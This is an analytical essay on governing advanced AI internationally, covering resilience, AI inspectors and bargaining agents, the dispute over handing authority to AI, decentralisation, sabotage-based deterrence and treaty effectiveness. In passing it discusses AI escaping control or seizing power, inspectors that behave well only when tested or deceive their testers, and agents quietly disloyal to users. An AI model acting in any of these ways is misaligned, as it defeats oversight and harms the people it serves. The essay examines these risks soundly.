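Regulators can already impose graduated sanctions on companies, from a warning to the loss of a licence. Other states can restrict trade with a great power, but they have no accepted scale of penalties to apply to it. Starting with a small penalty also makes sense only if a first offence does limited damage, as when a fisher takes somebody else's spot and that person loses a day's catch.

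Disputes over technical questions can realistically be settled cheaply. Weyl and colleagues point out that engineers have agreed on internet standards through an open process that began in 1969, and AI companies could similarly settle on common safety tests. But if the United States accused China of secretly training a prohibited model, the two countries would have no quick and cheap court that both accepted.

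Ostrom's principles therefore fit an industry under one government much better than they fit rival states. She was cautious about applying them globally. In *Science* in 1999, she and four colleagues warned that rapid change makes past lessons less useful, and that people have only one globe to experiment with.

### Errors that people can survive

The fishers of Alanya could survive a bad season while they improved their rules. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, however, Irving (2026) fears that the answers about AI will come too late, and puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

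Much depends on whether people can recover from their mistakes. Suppose a society has to make 100 independent decisions about AI and gets each one right 99% of the time. Its chance of making no mistakes is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Getting 99% of decisions right is an excellent record if the society can correct its mistakes, but if any one mistake would be fatal, the society will probably not survive.

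Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Watney cites the scientist Michael Nielsen's comparison with fire, which people made less dangerous mainly through building codes, detectors, insurance and fire services rather than safer matches. The goal of resilience is to keep most errors small enough to survive. For example, after automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that pause trading.

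Kapoor and Narayanan's best example is computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Attackers could use these programs, but defenders had better access to their own systems and used the same programs to find flaws and fix them. For biological weapons, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. Restricting access to powerful AI would fail as soon as somebody found a cheap way to train it.

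Restrictions on a technology can be mistakes too. The US government once treated encryption software as a weapon and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some. Courts and officials later undid most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

This reply is good where the danger comes from people misusing AI, since most attacks would harm only part of society. It is much weaker against a superintelligence that escapes control, because that could cause extinction, which would leave no one to recover. For this case, Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that limited access, monitoring and automatic shutdowns can stop even very capable systems from gaining dangerous power. They don't expect AI to be much more capable than people assisted by AI. If they are wrong about that, the safeguards may fail against the most dangerous systems.

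They admit that some of their proposals, such as promoting competition through open models, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these proposals cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so a government that changed course could only prevent future releases.

Resilience also requires legislators to provide money, agencies to work together, and thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies to improve their defences. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is not known for doing such things well and that its efforts so far have been underwhelming, but they think this is a reason to get better at ordinary policymaking. One great advantage of their approach over a halt is that partial success is useful. If only half of a country's hospitals secure their computers, those hospitals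 are still safer, whereas Yudkowsky says that a ban without Iceland would save nobody.

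## The view that AI can supply the missing capacity

Securing thousands of hospitals, negotiating a treaty and auditing an AI company all take skilled people, and governments are always short of them. AI may soon do much of this work cheaply, and some people expect it to supply much of the capacity that today's institutions lack.

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue for this view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research nonprofit Forethought. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI's abilities once AI does much of the research that improves it.

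### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the inventions and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a much riskier decision.

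If AI sped up technological change, people would still think at their old speed, and elections would still come every few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through a normal century of technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If everything sped up equally, including thinking and elections, the same events would only happen sooner.

They think advanced AI will probably bring a century of progress in a decade. They estimate that this would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, because discoveries get harder to make and researchers get in each other's way. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, or about 50% in ten years. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows five-fold a year after it matches the human total, which is almost ten-million-fold in a decade.

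This leaves ample room for experiments that AI cannot speed up, such as clinical trials. Slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor stress, would lessen the effect of most inventions, but a new weapon can be dangerous even if only one army adopts it.

### What can wait for better AI

If people build a superintelligence that does what they want, they could ask it to solve their other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would work for some problems but come too late for many.

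| Challenge | Can it wait for superintelligence? |
|---|---|
| Building things atom by atom; technology that changes people's preferences | Mostly yes, because these will probably come late |
| AI systems seizing control; people using AI to seize power; new weapons; damage to public reasoning | No, because these may come before AI that is good enough to help |
| Races that reward recklessness; permanent regimes; rights for digital minds; claims to resources in space | Not entirely, because some chances to act will disappear first |

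For example, people could use AI to seize power before AI can seize it alone. If they succeeded, they would also control the later superintelligence, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance.

Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it, so they could agree now that the winner will share. Once one country had won, it would have no reason to sign such an agreement and little reason to keep one it had already signed. This is the commitment problem again, and MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI can help with it too, for instance through "treaty bots" that enforce an agreement between two countries.

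### Bargaining by AI agents

Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, wants AI to make negotiation almost free. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining cost nothing, a polluter and its neighbours could find a deal that left them all better off, without regulation. In practice it costs too much to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce them, so governments impose crude rules instead.

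Krier expects everyone to have an AI agent that bargains for them. If a child has asthma, the family's agent could set a high price for letting diesel trucks use their street. A delivery truck's agent would add up the residents' prices and compare the total with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour had to get to hospital, the agents would drop their prices to clear the road.

However, making bargaining easier does not make people honest. Krier considers a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner on a street. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, software turns these figures into a single offer, and everyone gets the same price. Krier argues that exaggerating would risk preventing the deal without raising anyone's payment.

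An owner can sometimes gain by exaggerating the price they would accept. Suppose a developer would pay up to $1 million in total to ten owners, with each receiving the same amount. Nine would accept $50,000, but the tenth wants $80,000, so satisfying everyone costs $800,000. If the tenth owner claims to need $95,000, the total rises to $950,000. The deal still goes through, and the exaggeration earns that owner an extra $15,000. But a claim of $105,000 would raise the total to $1.05 million and prevent a deal that would have benefited everyone. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, which proposes AI delegates that negotiate through a neutral mediator, concedes that mathematical theorems rule out removing every such incentive.

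Unlike the homeowners, the United States and China can easily identify a possible deal, in which both hold back, but neither can be sure that the other will keep it. Krier's scheme relies on courts to make the truck company pay, but he accepts that no outside court can hold a ruler to a promise. He also leaves catastrophic dangers such as engineered diseases to the state. AI agents could still help diplomats find better terms, particularly in talks between many countries, but somebody would have to check compliance.

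### An inspector that keeps secrets

An AI inspector might meet China's objection that inspections would expose model weights, because engineers can make it forget what it has read.

In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) describe how an AI model could inspect a company's code for a regulator. The company and the regulator agree on a model and an exact question, such as whether the company stores customer data unsafely. Engineers lock both into a sealed system. The model reads the code, answers only YES or NO, and keeps no memory of what it saw.

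Cryptography can already do this for simple calculations, such as finding out which of two people is richer without revealing either fortune, but it is impractical for judging large amounts of code and documents. The AI inspector can make such judgements, but its guarantee is weaker because it depends on a competent and trustworthy model rather than a mathematical proof.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a prototype that runs language models in a protected area of a computer. The hardware signs a statement of which program it is running, so all parties can check what is running. The model's answers could still reveal secrets, so Duddu and He trained it to resist such leaks and added a monitor that rewords suspicious answers. Very little leaked in their tests, but they left out attacks that exploit clues such as a computer's timing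 or power use. Everyone also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, which Duddu and He say might be Intel or Nvidia. China might well refuse to, because both companies are American.

Even YES and NO answers reveal information, and twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility from a million, so the parties would have to limit the questions as well as the answers. An essay in the security magazine War on the Rocks points out that better AI analysis helps inspectors detect violations but also helps them infer secrets they were not supposed to learn. A government that receives only a NO may also want more evidence before it stakes its security on that answer.

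A cheat could also show the inspector false records or hide a data centre. Forethought suggests that an AI auditor should report how good its access was and whether anyone tried to mislead it. That would help with false records, but finding hidden data centres would take other methods. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is hopeful that new technical checks can make rules credible without exposing secrets.

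### Analysis for officials

AI can also serve the more modest purpose of helping officials understand what is happening, and much of this is already possible. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse complained that British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best publicly available models. They want governments to change their purchasing rules, arrange confidentiality with AI companies and train staff before a crisis.

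AI could also help auditors compare what an institution tells the public with its internal records. Forethought cites the British Post Office, whose computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. It thinks AI can already do the basic work fairly reliably, with people reviewing the most important findings. But giving auditors access to more records might require new laws, and the institutions may resist.

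Better advice from AI also helps only officials who want it. Officials could already listen to impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for loyalty and shared ideology, as MacAskill and Moorhouse observe. Experiments on AI-aided forecasting and deliberation can test whether the advice is good, but they can't show whether ministers will follow it.

### Which arrives first

All of this depends on useful and trustworthy tools arriving before the dangers they are meant to address. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that even slightly faster development of a protective tool could matter, because the tool might then arrive before the danger.

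Suppose the tools come first, and two rival countries have inspectors they both trust before either is close to superintelligence. If each country would hold back once it was confident the other would too, the inspectors could make restraint possible. The slower pace would leave more time to build the next set of tools.

If the danger comes first, the outcome depends on whether people can recover from it. A wave of AI-assisted fraud would do a lot of harm, but better detection would still be useful a year later. But if a president used AI-run police to seize power, the auditing tools that might have exposed the plot would arrive too late, and the president would control them.

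The head start could be short even if the tools come first. As a hypothetical example, an AI inspector might need to handle tasks half as long as those involved in designing a dangerous weapon. The length of tasks AI can handle has recently doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the inspector would become possible only four to seven months before the weapon. If it had to handle tasks only an eighth as long, the lead would be 12 to 21 months. In that time, engineers would have to build and test the inspector, and governments would have to learn to trust it and write it into a treaty.

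Forethought would lengthen the lead by collecting training data, designing good tests and reserving computing power for protective tools. It thinks this could bring the most commercially attractive tools forward by only weeks or months, but neglected ones perhaps by years. The view's main practical advantage is that this work, unlike a halt, does not require a rival's consent. But rivals would still both have to agree to use an inspector between them, and Forethought expects diplomats to adopt such tools more slowly than businesses.

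If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can tell what an advanced AI would pursue, nobody can be sure that an AI inspector is trustworthy. Supporters of AI inspection must therefore hope that an AI can be capable enough to inspect a laboratory while still too weak to deceive the people who test it. This may be true of today's systems, but it becomes harder to rely on as they improve.

### Whom the tools would serve

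An AI agent that bargains for you may also work for the company that made it. The economists' chapter *The Coasean Singularity?* points out that firms will design these agents and make money from them. Krier replies that customers will abandon disloyal agents, and that governments could give poorer people vouchers for good ones. Competition should help when customers can recognise bad service, but you might never notice if your agent got you a slightly worse deal in each of a thousand small negotiations.

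Even a loyal agent can't make up for a weak bargaining position. Krier acknowledges that a poor farmer might accept a low price for the right to pollute because they need cash. In another of his examples, a health insurer offers you a discount if your agent discourages you from buying sugary food. If most people accepted, anyone who wanted to keep their diet private might pay more, even though the offer sounds voluntary.

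Forethought admits that wealthy actors may get the best tools first, and that confidential bargaining could help companies fix prices or a small group plot a coup. It still favours developing some of these tools, partly because it thinks somebody will build them anyway. Wide access would reduce the danger from a small elite, but not the danger from the agents themselves. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier, continued* (2025), Krier and four colleagues later warned that many limited agents working together might reach the abilities of AGI before any single system did. They want safeguards for groups of agents as well as individual ones.

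### Rulers that people cannot understand

If AI tools were loyal and worked well enough, people might want them to make the decisions. Parliaments already delegate power to experts, such as central bankers. Rost argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) that this delegation works because the experts are not vastly more intelligent than everyone else. Legislators can ask a central bank to explain its decisions, judge the explanation and take its powers away.

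Rost evaluates a superintelligence with authority over a limited field against six tests: legitimacy, accountability, people's ability to correct it or shut it down, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience. The arrangement has structural failures on four. Better design might fix the problems with scope and resilience. The other two failures are that citizens could not follow the reasons for decisions and would always be at the mercy of a far more capable ruler, however kind. Rost thinks fixing these would require new political theory.

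Rost also finds that the safeguards would fail together. A court, an auditor and a parliament normally check an official separately, but if none of them can tell whether an AI's explanation is true, having all three adds little protection over having one.

This objection is strong against rule by AI but weaker against AI assistance, because people can often check a result without following the reasoning behind it. They can read a proposed treaty, compare forecasts with what happened, or hide known violations in a set of records and count how many the AI finds. Such tests are less convincing if the AI can recognise them and behave well only during them.

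### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether humanity should hand authority to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are demonstrably safer.

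Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

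Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". Castro (2026) reports in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Neither Wang nor Altman named Anthropic.

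Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, including using it to develop its successors without enough human supervision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

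Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with this criticism.

Judging by their stated positions, Amodei, Altman and Wang all oppose letting AI govern society. Amodei's distinction is useful, but some tasks are part of governing. An AI that reports a treaty violation to diplomats is doing a task, but if its report automatically triggers sanctions, as a treaty bot's might, it is also exercising power over a state.

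Competition could also push countries to hand control to AI even if none of them wants to. Amodei has said that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. An army that waits for a human decision may lose to one that doesn't, so each side could more safely keep people in charge if it knew the other was doing the same.

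## The view that power should stay dispersed

A world authority that could inspect every army and every laboratory might end such races, but if it turned tyrannical, nobody outside it would be strong enough to stop it. People can flee a national dictatorship, and foreign powers may defeat or outlast it, but a world dictatorship would have no foreign rivals and could use AI to watch everybody. Some people therefore think that a body strong enough to govern AI worldwide would be more dangerous than having none.

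Liberals and realists who want power to stay dispersed disagree about who should hold it. Liberals want it spread among citizens, companies and governments that can restrain each other. Realists, who think security depends on the balance of power between states, want each great power to be able to stop the others.

### The narrow corridor

The liberal argument draws on *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that freedom needs a state strong enough to protect people and a society strong enough to restrain the state. An "absent Leviathan" is a state too weak to keep order, and a "despotic Leviathan" is one that nobody can restrain. Free societies live in the corridor between the two. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) repeats some of the book's examples, with the Democratic Republic of the Congo as an absent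 Leviathan, China as a despotic one, and Britain in the corridor.

The corridor is narrow because the state and society both keep trying to gain power, so a country stays inside only if they grow stronger together. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that AI could push a country out on either side.

AI could make the state too strong by making laws easier to enforce. In 2022 American regulators had Tesla recall self-driving software that had learned from human drivers to roll through empty junctions instead of stopping. Rolling through is illegal, but police officers can overlook it when a person does it. If AI watched every camera, the state could punish every such offence, and laws that people tolerate because officers apply them leniently would become oppressive. The state could enforce a ban on protests just as thoroughly.

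AI could also make the state too weak if private groups adopted it faster than officials did. Criminals could hide behind false identities and complex financial structures, and billions of AI agents could generate more activity than any agency could track.

Bullock and colleagues write about national governments, but their argument is in one way stronger against a world authority, because the newspapers, courts, parties and unions that restrain governments are mostly national. However, authority can also be too weak to stay in the corridor, and today's international order, in which nobody can reliably stop a great power, looks much like an absent Leviathan. The argument therefore supports keeping any world authority weak enough to restrain, rather than having none. An inspectorate that counted chips but had no army would be much less frightening than a world police force, but also less able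 to stop a determined state.

### Defensive and decentralised technology

Vitalik Buterin wants to reduce the need for a strong authority. He co-founded Ethereum, a financial network that runs on many independent computers. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he objects to giving a few people "extreme and opaque power" and hoping they use it wisely. One of his examples is the OpenAI board, which tried to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 and would not explain its reasons in any detail until employees threatened to quit.

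Buterin cites the Chinese proverb "the sky is high, the emperor is far away" and argues that AI could remove two limits on even despotic rulers, their limited attention and their reliance on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and he fears an equally small elite could rule a whole country. He also worries about companies and crowds. In a later essay, which ChainCatcher published in translation, he argues that the powerful forces behind progress should balance each other.

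He calls his programme "d/acc", in which the d stands for defensive, decentralised or differential and the rest for acceleration. The idea is to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack. Buterin's model is Switzerland, which can leave a great deal of power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Technology could do the same job elsewhere:

- Air filters, ultraviolet light and faster vaccines could contain a pandemic without compulsory measures.
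- Cryptography can let people prove that they are citizens of a country without revealing which citizens they are.
- Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, attaches corrections to posts when users from across the political spectrum approve them, so no central office has to decide what is true.

All this would be useful even if AI turned out to be harmless. But dispersal also leaves many people with dangerous abilities, and defence may not keep up. Buterin points out that anyone can already design a genetic sequence and have a laboratory make and deliver it within five days. He hopes the world will one day be able to detect a new disease and distribute vaccines within a month. Even then, an engineered virus would have a month to spread, although cleaner air would slow it. If defences failed against such a weapon, it would be one of Bostrom's black balls, and dispersal would have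 put it within reach of the few people who want to use it.

Buterin also concedes that decentralised groups are bad at dealing with harmful behaviour. He once advised Gitcoin, a scheme in which small donations determine how a larger fund is shared out. People could support a project but not oppose one, so he proposed letting them pay $1 to take money from a project they thought harmful, but many participants hated the idea.

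An online response, *reply to vitalik on d acc*, objects that the programme depends on its followers choosing to build only suitable technology, and on later generations doing the same. Incentives tend to shape culture, so that choice may not last if offensive technology pays better. A government could improve the incentives by funding defences, but it would then have to decide which technologies counted as defensive.

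In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Buterin goes beyond defence and proposes making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that weren't enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% in a "soft pause". Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies renewed their permission every week. The permission would cover all the chips or none, so nobody could switch off only a rival's. This rule is a clever limit on whoever controls the switch, but the system would still be a global off switch, and the great powers would have to agree to install it.

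### The American case against international governance

The US government also opposes a world authority, mainly to protect economic growth and American leadership. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". He also said that the Department of Justice would watch AI closely and that the country would continue to lead safely and responsibly.

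Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, had given a fuller version of the argument in June. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction. He offered "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative for countries that want to control their entire AI supply chain at home. Under this definition, a country is sovereign if it can contribute to future breakthroughs in partnership with other free-market economies.

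American courts can deal with many harms that American companies cause, but they cannot stop a foreign laboratory from building something dangerous. Foreigners also have no vote on how the United States regulates its own laboratories. The policy would not disperse power very widely either, since most of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters is in the United States.

*뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026), a South Korean news report, describes a proposal by President Macron of France that countries pool their money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model, because nobody wants to be a great power's vassal. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, argued that rivals had managed a shared existential danger during the Cold War and should do so again. China is not opposed to oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed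 for AI?* (2026), though China risks little by being open to a system that the United States is blocking.

### A world government that nobody planned

A world authority may emerge even if people reject the idea. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that whoever first builds AGI could become the world's government without anybody intending it. The project's leaders would decide whom the AI obeyed. If the AI then improved very quickly, they might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm every other country without bloodshed, which would leave them to choose what happened next.

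Forethought calls this speculative, and it would require AI to improve very fast, for a long time, and mostly inside one project. But if it is even fairly likely, a country that refuses to negotiate a world authority risks getting one with no agreed limits.

Forethought tentatively suggests that a coalition of democracies should run the project under temporary rules. Moving from one ruler to a government that represents 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while extending representation to all 8 billion multiplies it by only another 80. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, because otherwise a country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. Countries left out would receive large benefits and guarantees of their sovereignty.

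Nobody could enforce the guarantees against a superintelligent coalition, which is the commitment problem. Forethought recognises that frightened outsiders might steal the model or attack the data centres. The realists want to use that threat to keep the peace.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

During the Cold War, neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without expecting to be destroyed in return. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think a similar standoff, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), can prevent a dash for superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google.

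Suppose one state tries to build a superintelligence. If it loses control of the AI, every other state is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate them. Its rivals lose either way, so they have good reason to disable the project before it succeeds. A state that expects this has little reason to start. The threatened measures become steadily more severe:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and gain access to their devices and buildings.
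2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage the project, for example by corrupting its training data or making its chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Armed forces destroy the data centres or power plants.
5. The conflict widens to threats against things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, because computer projects are easy to sabotage and hard to protect. Putting a huge data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore believe that states already deter each other to some extent, without a treaty.

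For this to work, each state must know where its rivals' large data centres are and what they are used for. Above all, it must notice when a rival begins fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. It must also be able to tell such a project from an ordinary chatbot service, or it might attack the wrong data centre. Finally, it must know what its rivals will not tolerate and that they are ready to act. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, some by AI inspectors.

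"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes much less dispersal than Buterin does. It recommends tracking AI chips as governments track enriched uranium, and keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and small hostile states. This is a better answer to engineered diseases than hoping defences keep up. But it leaves the most powerful AI with a few governments and large companies, and the threat of sabotage from abroad does little to protect citizens from their own rulers.

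### What deterrence would need to work

In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, a developer gets 3 if both sides hold back and 4 if it races alone. If sabotage by a rival would leave it with 0, it does better to hold back when the chance of successful sabotage is above 25%. But if it values world dominance at 100 instead of 4, the chance must be above 97%. Deterrence therefore has to be most reliable in the situation that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, where superintelligence would let one state dominate the rest.

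A state can also try again after sabotage. If rivals had a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, the chance that at least one of ten succeeded would be about 65%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but argues that it would probably slow AI down rather than halt it permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree, since they don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope states will use the time to develop better ways of checking on each other.

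A rival's progress also has to be visible, and satellites cannot detect a new training method. Spies might learn of it, but a state that wrongly believed its rival was close to superintelligence could start a war.

It is also hard to say where to draw the line. AI takes over research gradually, with no unmistakable event like a nuclear test, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this has already begun. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AI-assisted research from fully autonomous research, but a company could come very close to full autonomy while keeping a few people nominally in charge. An earlier line, such as a limit on the size of training runs, would be easier to check but would also stop projects that are not dangerous.

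States would then need time to react. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a case in which autonomous research speeds up progress tenfold. If a rival took three months to notice, confirm the evidence and decide what to do, the project would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in two and a half years.

Secret sabotage is hard to use as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues like it partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, so an attack can pass for an ordinary fault and cause little diplomatic trouble. But a government that blames a software bug has not learned that its rivals will stop it. A state also can't easily prove in advance that it is able to attack, because revealing a weakness in a rival's computers lets the rival fix it. Missiles deter better in this respect because they still work after the enemy has seen them.

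The most serious danger that *Against racing to AGI* describes is military escalation. If states protected their projects well against hackers and other saboteurs, rivals could threaten them only with missile strikes, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states reduce this risk by building data centres far from cities, making clear which attacks would follow which provocations, and agreeing not to fortify the data centres. These precautions are sensible, but they require much of the negotiation that deterrence was supposed to avoid. As a precedent, Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. The United States withdrew from it 30 years later.

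## Do states and democracies keep long-term commitments?

Thirty years is a long time for a treaty between enemies to last, but one treaty isn't enough to judge how well states usually keep their promises. The world has more than 250,000 treaties, and for a long time nobody had brought together the research on whether they work. Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law in Toronto, and colleagues did so in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2022).

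### What treaties achieve on average

Hoffman recounts in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, published by Democracy Without Borders, that the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records over ten years. It found 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties, then pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Such a study might test, for example, whether child labour fell faster in countries that had joined a treaty than in those that had not. To compare these varied results, the team converted them to a common scale that shows how clearly an effect stands out from chance.

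Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall, and a few may have done harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that the worst results came from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies linked to an increase in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

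Trade is different partly because the victim of a breach can respond in kind. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions and can bring claims against members that break their word. If Japan shut out American beef, the United States could shut out Japanese cars. Governments can't usefully retaliate in kind when another government tortures its own citizens.

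Outside trade and finance, penalties such as fines or expulsion were the only treaty design feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This is evidence against the idea that better inspection, by people or AI systems, would be enough to make an AI treaty work.

The effects were largest when measured from the signing of a treaty, much smaller from ratification, and absent from the date when the treaty became legally binding. Poirier and Hoffman think the social pressure of negotiating and signing leads governments to change their behaviour. Alternatively, governments may sign when they have already begun to change. Under either explanation, the legal obligation did little to make governments keep their promises later.

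These averages cover only treaties between more than two countries, so they leave out every treaty between Washington and Moscow alone. Some treaties may also have looked ineffective because nobody had studied them well, and nobody can count the nuclear wars that a treaty prevented. The synthesis is still a good reason to expect little from a new treaty until somebody shows what makes it different, so it helps to look at particular treaties.

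### Promises that cost little

Some scholars of international law are more optimistic, because states generally obey the treaties they sign, mostly without any threat of punishment. They blame most breaches on vague wording or weak administration, and prefer to address these problems through discussion rather than penalties.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply with an analogy about school orchestras. A school board member who has cut the music budget attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make equally few mistakes, although hers now rehearse 75% less, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating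 one that they expect to break, so high compliance may mean only that the treaties require little of them.

Downs and colleagues judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. A deeper treaty makes cheating more tempting, so it needs stronger punishments.

Governments would probably comply almost perfectly with an agreement to share AI safety research, but we would learn almost nothing from this about whether they could keep to a halt in AI development. A halt would be about as demanding as a treaty can get, since the leading states would be giving up something they are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars to obtain. The same problem affects Hoffman's finding on penalties. Governments may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply, so adding penalties to a more demanding treaty might help less than the averages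 suggest.

### Four agreements on dangerous technologies

The agreements below differ in how much they required of their members and in what happened to those who broke them.

| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | 24 at first, now every UN member | About 190 | Nearly 190 | 2 |
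| Substitutes for what members gave up | Other chemicals, often from the same companies | Nuclear power, and for some an ally's protection | Other weapons | Each side kept up to 1,550 deployed warheads |
| Checking | National reports, plus measurements of the air | Inspectors at civil nuclear sites | None | Inspections and exchanges of data |
| Penalties | Loss of trade | UN sanctions, which five nuclear powers can veto | A complaint to the UN Security Council, with the same vetoes | The other side can stop complying |
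| Rewards | Money for poorer countries | Help with civil nuclear technology | Very little | Knowledge of the rival's forces |
| In 2026 | In force and still expanding | In force but divided | In force without inspectors | Expired |

The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments negotiated the treaty two years after scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, rich countries stopped using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals damaging the layer, by 1995, and the rest of the world stopped by 2010. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) credits the protocol with halting 99% of the production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

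No other environmental treaty has done as well, but ozone was a fairly easy problem. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* notes that some researchers call it "benign" for the European Community, because its members wanted much the same thing. It was easier still for the United States. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that, even if no other country joined in, cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly through fewer deaths from skin cancer. In the terms of the earlier game, the United States was better off holding back no matter what other countries did. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, also expected to sell the replacements.

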